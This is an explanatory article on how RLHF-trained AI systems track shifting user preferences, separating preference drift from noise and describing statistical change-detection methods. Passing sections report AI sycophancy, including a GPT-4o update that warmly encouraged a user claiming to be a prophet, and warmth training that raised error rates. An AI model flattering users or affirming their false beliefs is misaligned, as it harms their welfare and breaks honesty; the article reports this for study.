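# Changing user preferences and how an AI system can track a moving alignment target

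## What an alignment target is and how it can move

AI alignment is the field of making AI systems act as people intend. The alignment target is what developers mean a system to serve, either people's preferences or their welfare, meaning how well their lives go. Developers cannot specify either directly, so they train the system on a measurable proxy, such as ratings, clicks or a score that predicts them. They collect the data for the proxy before people use the finished system. In the meantime, people's preferences may change, or the proxy may stop correlating with their welfare.

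The best-known method of training on such a proxy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the chatbot ChatGPT made famous. It tunes a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next.

### Training on human comparisons

OpenAI described the basic method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The method starts with a model that can only continue text and may respond to a question with more questions. Contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 requests, and the developers trained the model to imitate answers like these.

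Next, a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same request. Each ranking splits into pairs, so nine answers give 36 pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that comparisons are used because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

The developers then fit a reward model, a second network that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, connects those numbers to the raters' choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same request, then

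P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each pair the quantity to minimise is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is large when the rejected answer has the higher score.

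*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this objective does not require absolute scores. Only the differences between scores affect its predictions, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes none of them. A high score therefore means that raters would probably have picked the answer over the alternatives, but not that the answer helped anyone, since all the alternatives may have been wrong.

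In the last stage the developers optimise the policy, the rule that maps requests to answers, which here is the language model itself. The model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed too far, this ends in what Lambert describes as repeated text, switches of language, or mathematics that is easy to follow and extremely wrong. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty. Training maximises

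the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where x is a request and y the policy's answer. The reference is an earlier version of the model, most often the one trained on demonstrations. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the reference, and it is zero when the two agree. The number β sets the price of moving away. After this stage the developers deploy the model, that is, release it to users.

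Current systems go through more stages than this. In some stages, a program checks answers to mathematical or coding problems, and in others an AI model makes the comparisons instead of a person. The correct answer to a mathematical problem doesn't change, so a moving target is mainly a problem for the stages that rely on human judgement.

### Where time enters

These steps happen at different times. Raters compare answers over several weeks; Lambert gives the example of a six-week contract with weekly deliveries. Developers then fit the reward model's scoring rule to those comparisons and train the policy against it, and the public uses the policy later still. Neither formula includes the date of a step. Unless the developers discount old feedback, the fitting step gives a comparison from the first week the same weight as one from the last. The scoring rule then stays fixed while the policy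 trains.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, call the result a "static snapshot" of preferences. Direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, has the same property. Tomašev and colleagues also find the assumption of fixed preferences in personalised assistants, which take their current estimate of a user's preferences as the target. The assumption comes partly from the history of reinforcement learning, which developed around rewards that a designer could treat as stable, such as a game score. Human preferences, by contrast, "constantly drift", in Lambert's words.

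Accounts differ on how far alignment relies on a single snapshot of preferences. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, describes the traditional pipeline as one pass over a static dataset, which developers must rerun in full to take in later changes. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely work in a single pass, and developers keep updating the preference data, reward models and safety policies. The InstructGPT paper already allowed for repeated rounds of training, although most of its comparisons came from models trained only on demonstrations.

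The two accounts are compatible if the target is fixed within each round of training but can change between rounds. Retraining shortens the time that developers rely on one snapshot, but they still can't tell from it which of their old comparisons hold. Retraining is also slow. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) ranks changes to a model's weights as the slowest of the feedback loops that can correct its behaviour.

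### Preference, approval and welfare

In the narrow sense, a preference is a ranking in which a person would rather have A than B. Approval is a favourable reaction to a particular answer at a particular moment, such as clicking a thumbs-up button. Welfare may differ from both. For example, someone may prefer frank advice in general but approve of a flattering answer this evening, and be worse off next month for having acted on it.

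Training data mostly record something close to approval, often from someone other than the user. The InstructGPT raters had not written the requests, and the paper concedes that they could interpret a request differently from what the user intended. The raters also prioritised helpfulness when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so the target shifted even within one project. Tomašev and colleagues relay a more general objection from Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors, who see a rater's choice as a judgement that an answer is good of its kind in a given context. On this view, preferences stand in for values, norms and reasons, and are not a proper target themselves.

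Users' approval diverged publicly from their welfare in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it extremely sycophantic, meaning that its answers matched what users wanted to hear. Lambert describes a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet" and received warm encouragement. Comparisons that reward a supportive tone over accuracy can reinforce this behaviour.

### An assistant with two adjustable qualities

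An example with invented numbers illustrates these distinctions. Suppose a developer can adjust only an assistant's warmth and accuracy, and measures both in comparable units. One more unit of warmth raises approval by 0.8, and one more unit of accuracy raises it by 0.6, so the approval weights are (0.8, 0.6). The welfare weights are (0.6, 0.8).

Approval and welfare usually move together, since an improvement in either warmth or accuracy raises both. They can move in opposite directions when one quality is traded for the other. A change that adds one unit of warmth and removes one unit of accuracy raises approval by 0.2 and lowers welfare by 0.2. If the approval figures serve as Bradley-Terry scores, raters pick the warmer, less accurate answer 55% of the time, and a policy trained on their choices will give up accuracy for warmth whenever it has to trade them one for one. The angle between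 the two sets of weights determines how much of a gain in approval carries over to welfare.

Such trade-offs do occur. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models on real conversations in which they had rewritten the answers in a warmer style. They then asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers. Warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user had stated a false belief. As a control, they trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals to 13 points below, which suggests that the warmth, rather than the extra training, caused the additional errors.

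The study didn't measure approval or welfare, so its results can't determine the weights. They also suggest that a developer may be unable to change one setting without changing the other, which the example doesn't account for.

### Three changes that look alike in the data

Suppose the developer compares users' ratings with a later measure of how those users fared, and finds that the two no longer correlate as they did before. This could happen for at least three reasons.

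People's preferences may have changed. Users who once enjoyed a chatty assistant grow tired of it, and the approval weights move from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8). When shown the same two answers again, the same person now chooses the warmer, less accurate one 45% of the time, down from 55%. The change brings approval into line with welfare, whose weights stay fixed in this example, but it could as easily have moved approval away from welfare.

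Either way, the old reward model is out of date. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that if preferences keep changing after training, the trained model's error grows over time. *PREFER* (2026), which covers personalised review summaries, represents preference change in much the same way as the example. In one test, the simulated user's weight shifted gradually from one aspect of the reviews to another over a fixed period. The system's estimates lagged behind this shift because feedback arrived only after each interaction.

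Preferences may instead have stayed the same while the link between the proxy and welfare changed. This link is causal, not just a correlation. It is how much welfare changes when a change to the system raises the proxy. A shift in the approval weights also alters the link, because raising approval then requires different changes to the assistant, but here those weights stay fixed. Imagine that users once checked what the assistant told them and now act on it directly. They like the same answers as before, so the approval weights remain (0.8, 0.6). But mistakes now harm them more, and the welfare weights move to, for example, (0.28, 0.96). Giving up a unit of accuracy for a unit of warmth still raises approval by 0.2, but it now lowers welfare by 0.68 instead of 0.2. New comparisons would look like the old ones, and a reward model fitted to them would be the same.

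Tomašev and colleagues describe a related mechanism in a mathematical model of people and their personal assistants. The model distinguishes the user's values, the assistant's estimate of those values, and the values that would serve the user best in the current environment. How much people use the assistant depends on how close its estimate is to their values. The utility they get depends on how close both the estimate and their values are to those that would serve them best. If the environment changes while the assistant's estimate stays close to the user's values, use remains high but utility falls, which Tomašev and colleagues call a "trust trap". This result follows from the way they define use, and they acknowledge that the model treats every change in the environment as one that people ought to follow. The model shows how the trap could work but doesn't measure how common it is.

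The third possibility is that the mixture of requests, raters or answers behind the data changes while every individual preference stays the same. Suppose half of all requests ask for comfort, where the approval weights on warmth and accuracy are (1.0, 0.4), and half ask for facts, where they are (0.6, 0.8). The average is (0.8, 0.6), as before. If requests for facts grow to three quarters, the average becomes (0.7, 0.7). People appear to value warmth less, though nobody's preferences have changed. The average welfare weights may shift for the same reason. Hiring new raters with different tastes can have the same effect on the approval figures.

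A changed preference can be hard to distinguish from a new kind of request. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) mentions novices whose preferences evolve as they gain expertise, and also users who tolerate speculation when exploring casually but want certainty for a critical decision. The novices' preferences have changed, but the other users may have had the same preferences all along and made a different kind of request. A static reward model handles both cases badly, but only the novices' old comparisons are out of date.

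The assistant's own answers also change the data. Once training has made nearly all of them warm, the answers in a pair differ mainly in accuracy, so comparing them reveals little about how much weight to give warmth. The reward model may also face material unlike its training data. Liu and colleagues report that reward models can perform worse when requests shift in subject or difficulty, or when the format of the reasoning in the answers changes. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) explains that optimisation can systematically favour answers that the preference model overvalues. A scoring error that hardly mattered among the original answers can then affect a large share of the new ones. This is one reason developers try to collect comparisons on answers from the current model or a closely related one.

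Showing an old pair to the same rater again helps to separate some of these cases. Apart from noise, the rater's choice will tend to differ if preferences have changed, and to stay the same if only the mixture or only the link between the proxy and welfare has changed. To detect a change in that link, the developer needs evidence about how users fare.

### Drift in the model's own values

A different problem arises when the target stays the same but the system changes. Further training can change a model's values, meaning the ends that its behaviour consistently promotes. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the warmth study, cites research in which fine-tuning on narrow material, such as bad advice or insecure code, produced broad misalignment.

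In the example, drift of this kind would leave approval at (0.8, 0.6) and welfare at (0.6, 0.8). The old reward model would still predict what raters choose, but the assistant would have stopped producing the answers that score well. The developer would have to repair the assistant and would not need new preference data. Freezing the assistant's weights prevents this drift but does not protect against a moving target. An assistant that answers exactly as it did a year ago may give answers that people no longer want or that no longer do them good.

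## How much people's preferences change, and how much is noise

When raters see the same pair of answers again, they often choose differently even though their preferences haven't changed. They may misread an answer, get tired, or find the two so close that either will do. A different choice therefore doesn't by itself show a change of preference. This kind of variation is noise, whereas a change of mind is a shift in preference that lasts beyond the moment.

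The Bradley-Terry model allows for noise because it gives only the probability of each choice. If a person with fixed preferences picks A over B with probability p each time, independently, two of their choices will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). In the earlier example, raters chose the warmer answer 55% of the time, so a person who chose it at that rate would change their answer in 49.5% of repeats. Even when one answer scores two points higher and is chosen 88% of the time, the person would change their answer in 21% of repeats. A rate of changed answers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the same people would change their answers if their preferences stayed fixed.

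### Repeated choices between kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney when only one was available. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, the years of life a transplant would add, child dependants and past violent crimes. The analysis covers only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid responses in at least three of the five sessions. Only 132 participants completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and all five together took a little over eight days.

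Each session contained 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new order each time so that participants would be less likely to recognise them. In two of the six, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and four were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

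For each repeated comparison, the researchers calculated

response stability = times the participant gave their more frequent answer / times they saw the comparison

The score runs from 0.5 to 1. Someone who sees a comparison six times and chooses patient A five times scores 0.83. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and least often on the two lopsided ones. *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) had found a similar range with fewer than 50 participants per study. Its participants answered the same kidney questions in ten sessions over two weeks and changed their responses to controversial cases around 10 to 18% of the time.

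Two answers from the same person differ more often than these percentages suggest. Someone who departs from their usual answer 6% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give two different answers in 11% of repeats. Someone who departs from it 20% of the time will do so in 32% of repeats.

Responses were clearly less stable when the choice was harder. Keswani and colleagues used the comparisons that did not repeat to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then scored the two patients in each repeated comparison with the Bradley-Terry formula. They treated a choice as harder when the scores were closer. When the gap between the scores narrowed by a point, response stability fell by about 4 percentage points. Stability was also lower among participants who drew on more features, and somewhat lower among those who took longer to answer.

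Keswani and colleagues take these associations as a sign that the instability is more than random noise, but the effect of difficulty doesn't show that. A person with fixed preferences who makes random errors would also be less consistent on difficult choices, because a narrow lead brings p close to 50%, where 2p(1 − p) is largest.

Their other measure comes closer to testing for drift. They fitted a separate logistic model to each participant's 60 choices in each session, which gives an estimate of how that person was deciding that day. They then compared the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs of patients:

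model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 80% of the pairs and chance alone would give 50%, the score is 0.6. Identical predictions score 1.

Two such models will differ somewhat even if the person hasn't changed, because each is based on only 60 noisy choices. There is no obvious reason for that error to grow with the time between sessions, but the effect of drift should. Model stability fell as the gap widened, though the correlation was weak, at −0.12. Part of that fall may reflect people getting used to the task, because the longest gaps tend to begin with the first session.

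### Simpler rules and shifting weights

To explain the instability, Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on both measures. Most participants were either stable on both (147 people) or unstable on both (153), with about 50 in each of the mixed groups.

Participants with stable responses tended to simplify their decision rule over the sessions, relying more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. This could be because they got tired or because they worked out what they cared about by making choices, and their choices would look the same in both cases. If they were tired, a developer might trust the earlier, fuller judgements, but if they were learning what they cared about, the later ones would be the better guide.

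Some people's responses varied while their fitted models stayed stable. They kept using many features in much the same way, which is consistent with noise around a fixed preference. People whose responses and models were both unstable also used many features, but their feature weights changed the most between sessions. They may have treated each case on its own terms or answered more randomly. They answered faster than the first group, which suggests less deliberation. Random answers would also make the fitted weights change, so these changes are weak evidence that people changed their minds. The measure adds up all changes in the weights since the first session, so it can only rise, and the size of the rise is informative mainly in comparison with the other groups.

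Unstable participants were harder to predict. Neural networks built on the Bradley-Terry formula, each trained on one person's choices, were wrong 16 percentage points more often for participants unstable on both measures than for those stable on both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, a small language model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled choices, but its error rate was higher than the individual networks' in every group. Noise alone could produce such gaps, since random choices are hard to predict whether or not preferences change.

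A better test of drift is to train on one session and predict the later ones. For the people unstable on both measures, error rose with the number of questions since training in three of the four cases Keswani and colleagues tried, and the rise in the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance. In their appendix's regressions, a tenfold increase in the number of questions since training goes with roughly 1 to 5 percentage points of extra error, on top of a starting level of about 20 to 27%. Over a week or so, ageing data reduced these models' accuracy less than the unsteadiness present from the start.

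### Stated principles after 22 months

Preferences looked far more stable over a much longer interval. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 530 of the 1,500 people who had contributed in 2023 to PRISM, a dataset of preferences about chatbots. Each had written a short text at the time on how an AI model should behave in general. When shown that text about 22 months later, 488 (92%) agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences, even though the group had gained a good deal of experience with language models since writing it. The share who used them daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%.

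The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they asked people to do different things. Participants in the kidney study chose again each time without seeing their earlier answers, while PRISM participants saw their old text and only had to agree with it. The PRISM method favours consistency, because few people will reject their earlier wish for honest and respectful answers. Someone who had forgotten the text might have written a rather different one from scratch.

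The participants' later edits support this suspicion. Kirk and colleagues invited them to edit the text until it reflected their current preferences, and 248 did. Only 42 had not agreed with the old text, so at least 206 people endorsed it and then changed it. The edits were mostly small, averaging 121 characters, and some only tidied the wording. Others relaxed a rule, added conditions to it or replaced it. When the researchers sorted the topics in the texts into 20 clusters, only a wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants. This comparison has the same weakness, since the 2025 texts are edited copies of the 2023 ones. It is also unclear whether people with settled views were more likely to return, although those who came back resembled the original group demographically.

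Stated principles may also be steadier than choices because they are less specific. A person can keep wanting answers that are both concise and thorough while giving more and more weight to thoroughness. There is little direct evidence on this. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that people's judgements about moral dilemmas were about as stable, on three measures, as their answers to two questionnaires on morality. Luttrell and Togans (2021), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, report from five longitudinal studies that attitudes are more stable when people see them as moral. That would make general moral convictions steadier than tastes, but a choice between two strangers with mixed medical records is not a general moral conviction.

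The kidney study also suggests that a person can keep giving the same account of their principles while deciding by a simpler rule. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings differed most from their actual choices among people with stable responses, who reported using more features than their choices showed.

PRISM-X also tested whether people's old ratings of AI answers were still useful. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 2023 ratings and had the same people compare them blind in 2025, with four models answering each opening request. Participants chose the model adapted to their own ratings 31.8% of the time, a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings 28.5% of the time, and the original model 22.0% of the time. Longer answers explain part of the advantage over the original model, but the personally adapted model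 kept some of it after the researchers adjusted for length. Some of what people rewarded in 2023 evidently still appealed to them. The same test was not run in 2023, so it is unclear how much of the effect had faded.

After talking to the four models in the experiment, participants ranked them and also rated each from 0 to 100. The model they rated highest was the one they ranked first in only 68.8% of trials. Their preferences can hardly have changed between the two questions, so the mismatch suggests noise, though the different formats may explain some of it.

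### Judging the same AI answers twice

Few studies ask people to repeat the comparisons used in training. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on assistants that use stored information about the user, is one that does. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs of answers again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers then dropped the weaker preferences from their modelling, in effect treating them as too noisy to learn from.

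With ten participants, the difference between strong and weak preferences could easily be chance. The overall figure looks similar to that for the least stable kidney comparisons, where two answers would disagree about 32% of the time. But the scales differ, because participants here could also answer "about the same", and switching to that option counted as a disagreement.

In *Twin-2K-500*, a larger study with a longer gap, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) had 2,058 Americans repeat 17 tasks after at least two weeks. Most were classic experiments on biases in judgement, and one consisted of 40 decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price. Average consistency was 81.72%. On yes-or-no questions the score is the share of matching answers, but on numerical questions an answer that changes only slightly still gets most of the credit, so the average doesn't mean that people changed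 18% of their answers.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight participants installed a browser extension that prompted them to rate a chatbot conversation straight away, and again when an email on a similar subject suggested they might have acted on the advice. Over two weeks this produced 71 pairs of ratings, about 44 hours apart on average. Participants changed their rating of trust in 40 pairs, and lowered it in 32 of those.

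Random error would normally push ratings up about as often as down, so this lopsided result suggests more than noise. But ratings that start near the top of a scale have little room to rise, and only one of the five qualities, trust, showed a statistically significant difference (p = 0.045). The interviews are more informative. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy was no longer in force. The participant presumably wanted accurate answers all along and discovered that this one was wrong, so the revision was neither noise nor a change of preference.

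These studies leave a gap between a few weeks and nearly two years. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls for datasets that follow people's conversations with AI over long periods. The controlled studies it lists ran for three to twelve weeks and mainly tested for effects of AI use such as loneliness or attachment, not for changes in which answers people prefer.

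### Why repeated choices are not enough

Choices reveal nothing about preferences unless one assumes something about the noise, as *Time will tell* (2018), a paper in economics, points out. A version of the Bradley-Terry formula with an explicit noise level s illustrates the problem:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / s)

Doubling the noise scale s has the same effect on choice rates as halving the difference between the two options' scores. Suppose someone chooses A over B 88% of the time in spring and 73% of the time in autumn. They may like A less than they did, or they may be paying less attention, and we can't tell which from choices between A and B, however many we collect. A reversal, where the person goes from usually choosing A to usually choosing B, is better evidence of a changed preference, because if errors are equally likely in either direction, noise can bring the rate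 down towards 50% but not past it. Establishing a reversal for one person still takes many answers to the same question.

A third answer from each person helps separate changes of mind from errors, which two answers can't do. Among people whose first two answers differ, if preferences are fixed and errors are independent, the third answer will match the second half the time, whatever the error rate. A followed by B is as likely as B followed by A, so neither answer predicts the third better than the other. If people have changed their minds for good, the third answer should match the second more than half the time.

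In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had participants rate the same acts three times, 6 to 8 days apart, in dilemmas where saving some people means sacrificing others. In a blog summary of the study, *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), they report that changes between the first two rounds did not tend to persist in the third. Scores on tests of reflective and open-minded thinking did not predict who would change. Most of the instability in that study therefore looks like noise.

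Even a change that persists may not be a change of mind, because fatigue can build up over five sessions and a shortcut can become a habit. A low mood can affect every answer in one session and be gone by the next, which breaks the assumption that errors are independent. Keswani and colleagues conclude that even choices collected over time rarely show why a particular person changed, and that developers also need data on people's reasoning.

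### Data that could tell them apart

Repeats within a session give the most direct estimate of noise, because preferences have little time to change. Suppose a person chooses A with probability p on one day and q on another, with independent errors. Then

disagreement between the days − average disagreement within each day = (p − q)²

If someone has a 90% chance of choosing an answer on one day and a 30% chance on another, answers from different days disagree 66% of the time, against an average of 30% within a day. The difference, 0.36, is the square of the 0.6 change in probability, so the method is weak for small changes. When the chance of choosing the warmer answer drops from 55% to 45%, disagreement rises only from 49.5% to 50.5%. Meanwhile, the share of people choosing that answer falls by ten points, which is much easier to spot, and formal tests for a change point rely on such shifts.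 But an average across people can hide individual changes that cancel out.

The kidney study has the data for such a comparison, since each session asked each repeated question twice. Response stability pools the repeats within sessions with those across sessions, but Keswani and colleagues have published the data, so others can separate them. Memory complicates the comparison, because people who recall what they answered ten minutes ago will agree with themselves too often, which makes the change between days look larger than it was.

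*Time will tell* shows that response times can also help recover preferences from noisy choices, because people generally decide faster when one option is clearly better to them. A drop from 88% to 73% would fit a weaker preference if answers were slower, but might point to carelessness if they were quick. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how people read pairs of AI answers before choosing between them. Those who went back and forth at least twice disagreed with other raters more often, which the researchers took as a sign of indecision. Developers could give hesitant choices less weight, though hesitation on a familiar question may also be an early sign that someone is changing their mind.

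Another approach is to measure the same preference in two ways. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) combines people's choices between options with the values they put on each option separately. Having both from the same person can improve predictions of that person's underlying choice, though the fullest version of the method assumes particular distributions for the noise and for the differences between people.

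None of these measures records a person's reasons. A developer can ask for them, and a new consideration, such as regret after acting on an answer, is better evidence of a real revision than a changed click. But people can misreport their reasons, like the kidney participants who overstated how many features they used. The developer can also show people their conflicting answers, give them time to think, and ask which one they stand by. Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out such inconsistencies to people who keep weighing many features at once.

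Showing people their old answers, as PRISM-X did with every participant, may nudge them towards consistency. A randomised comparison would measure that effect. Half the participants could write their principles afresh before seeing the old text, and the other half could see it first. If the first group's principles changed more than the second group's, the difference would show how much of the apparent stability came from seeing the old text.

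## Detecting a change in preference data

A developer rarely has enough answers from one person to tell a change of mind from noise. A group gives clearer evidence because chance differences between individual answers largely average out. If 60% of raters chose the warmer of two answers in spring and 50% choose it in autumn, the developer can calculate how often chance alone would produce a drop that large. To check for changes routinely, the developer chooses something to monitor, sets a baseline, computes a statistic for the departure from that baseline, and decides how large the statistic must be to raise an alarm.

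### Asking the same comparisons again

A fixed set of comparisons is the easiest thing to monitor. The developer saves some requests, each with two answers, and in every period asks a fresh sample of raters to choose between them. Because the comparisons stay the same, a change in the choices must come from the raters or from how the questions are presented. Keswani and colleagues repeated their kidney questions within days, whereas a developer would repeat its comparisons over months.

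The first period supplies the baseline. Suppose 60% of raters chose the warmer answer then, and the developer wants to notice if the true share falls to 50%. A suitable statistic is the difference between the two periods' shares divided by its standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from asking a limited number of people. The usual threshold is 1.96. If nothing has changed, the statistic will still lie beyond 1.96 in one direction or the other 5% of the time, which is the significance level. The number of answers then determines the power, the probability of an alarm when the change is real. For 80% power the developer needs

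n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

answers per period. The standard error is then about 3.6 percentage points, so an observed difference of 7 points or more raises the alarm. A fall from 60% to 55% would take about 1,530 answers per period, because halving the change roughly quadruples the number needed.

Rater mistakes increase the number of answers needed to detect a change. If 10% of answers flip at random, a true share of 60% appears as 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%, while a true share of 50% still appears as 50%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, and detecting it takes about 605 answers per period.

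A rise in the error rate between periods may also look like a change in preferences. To guard against this, the developer can include a few comparisons in which one answer is plainly better. If 95% of careful raters would choose that answer, a 10% error rate lowers the share to 86%. Such a drop suggests that raters have become less careful.

These calculations assume that answers are independent, which they often aren't. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Allowing for events that affect all votes in the same week raised the standard error of their main estimate from 0.07 to 0.18 points. Extra answers from the same week can't average out such an event, so spreading 385 answers over a month is better than collecting them in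 one afternoon.

The developer will also want to monitor more than one comparison. At a 5% significance level, 40 comparisons will typically produce about two false alarms per period. Dividing the 5% by 40 keeps the chance of any false alarm in a period to about 5%, but each comparison then needs about 810 answers instead of 385. Averaging related comparisons into one figure takes fewer answers, but it hides changes that cancel out.

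### Checking after every answer

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. A developer who tests once a month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but real changes then take longer to detect.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey methods that manage this trade-off by updating a statistic after every observation. The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It gives each new answer a score, the logarithm of how probable the answer would be after the change divided by how probable it was before. For a fall from 60% to 50%, a vote for the warmer answer scores ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.18, and a vote for the other answer scores ln(0.5/0.4) = +0.22. The statistic W starts at zero and follows the rule

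W after this answer = max(0, W before it + the answer's score)

Before the change, the scores average −0.02, so W keeps returning to zero. After the change, the scores average +0.02, so W tends to climb. The developer raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

When false alarms are rare, the average delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(average number of answers before a false alarm) / D

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new answer probabilities from the old ones, here 0.0204. If the developer tolerates one false alarm per 10,000 answers, b is 9.2 and the delay is about 450 answers. At 100 answers a week, that means a false alarm about every two years and a wait of four to five weeks after a real change. Tolerating ten times as many false alarms shortens the delay only to about 340 answers. If 10% of answers flip at random, D falls to 0.013 and the delay at the stricter setting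 grows to about 710.

In a simulation by Xie and colleagues, the average of a noisy series rose by a tenth of its standard deviation after 500 observations, too little to see by eye on a graph. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

This form of CUSUM requires the developer to specify the probabilities before and after the change. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, developed detectors for when both are unknown, including for bounded data such as yes-or-no answers. For each candidate pattern of stable behaviour, the method adds up the evidence against that pattern from every possible starting point. It raises an alarm only when the total is high for every candidate, meaning no stable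 pattern explains the data well.

With a threshold of 10,000, the average wait before a false alarm is at least 10,000 answers, and the chance of one within the first 500 is at most 5%. The developer can instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but detecting a real change then takes longer.

Neither version can detect a change that happens at the very start, because the data then look like stable data from the new distribution. The developer needs answers from before the change, and the guarantees on delay apply when there are many of them. If preferences changed before monitoring began, comparisons from the original training data are the only possible baseline.

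### Finding change points in past comparisons

A developer may have years of dated comparisons and want to know when preferences changed. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, address this problem for the Bradley-Terry model. They assume that each option's score stays constant for a while, then jumps at a change point. The number and dates of the change points are not known in advance.

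Their method divides the record into segments and fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each. It chooses the division that minimises

the sum of the segments' negative log-likelihoods + γ × number of segments

The first term measures how badly the fitted models predict the recorded choices. Adding a segment almost always improves the fit, even when nothing has changed, because the extra model can fit noise. Each extra segment therefore adds a penalty γ.

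Suppose 60% of the first 400 raters chose the warmer answer and 50% of the next 400 did. Before the penalty, the negative log-likelihood is 550.5 with a single segment fitted to all 800 choices and 546.5 with a separate segment for each group. The split lowers it by 4, so the method would accept the split with a penalty of 3 and reject it with a penalty of 5. To choose the penalty, γ, Li and colleagues fit the model to the odd-numbered comparisons using different values of γ and see which fitted model best predicts the even-numbered ones.

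A long record can be divided in too many ways to try each one. Dynamic programming avoids this by storing, for each moment, the lowest cost of dividing the record up to that point. For the next moment, the algorithm tries every possible start of the last segment, adds that segment's cost to the stored cost of everything before it, and keeps the lowest total. A second step then searches near each estimated change point for the date that fits best.

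The guarantee assumes that comparisons are independent and that pairs are drawn at random from a fixed list that links all the options directly or indirectly. No option can be so dominant that it almost never loses. The changes must also be large enough or far enough apart that the length of the shortest segment times the squared size of the smallest jump exceeds a bound, which grows with the number of options and change points. A jump half as large therefore needs segments four times as long. Under these conditions, the probability that the method finds the right number of change points approaches 1 as the record grows, and its errors in dating them become negligible relative to the length of the segments.

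In simulations, the method found the right number of change points in all 100 trials of each of four settings. With ten options and 500 comparisons between changes, it misplaced the worst-estimated change point by about nine comparisons on average. But these changes were drastic. One reversed the entire ranking, so an option that had beaten another 90% of the time now lost to it 90% of the time. A drop in an option's win rate from 60% to 50% would be much harder to locate.

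Han and Lee (2024), in *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates*, add measured features of the options. An option's score becomes

score = α + β₁ × feature 1 + β₂ × feature 2 + …

where α covers whatever the features leave unexplained. If the features are warmth and accuracy, the β values resemble the approval weights in the earlier example, and a change point is a moment at which α or the weights jump. The penalty comes from the principle of minimum description length, which favours the model that allows the shortest complete description of the data, including the description of the model itself. This removes the need to tune γ. A faster search discards starting points that can no longer belong to the best division.

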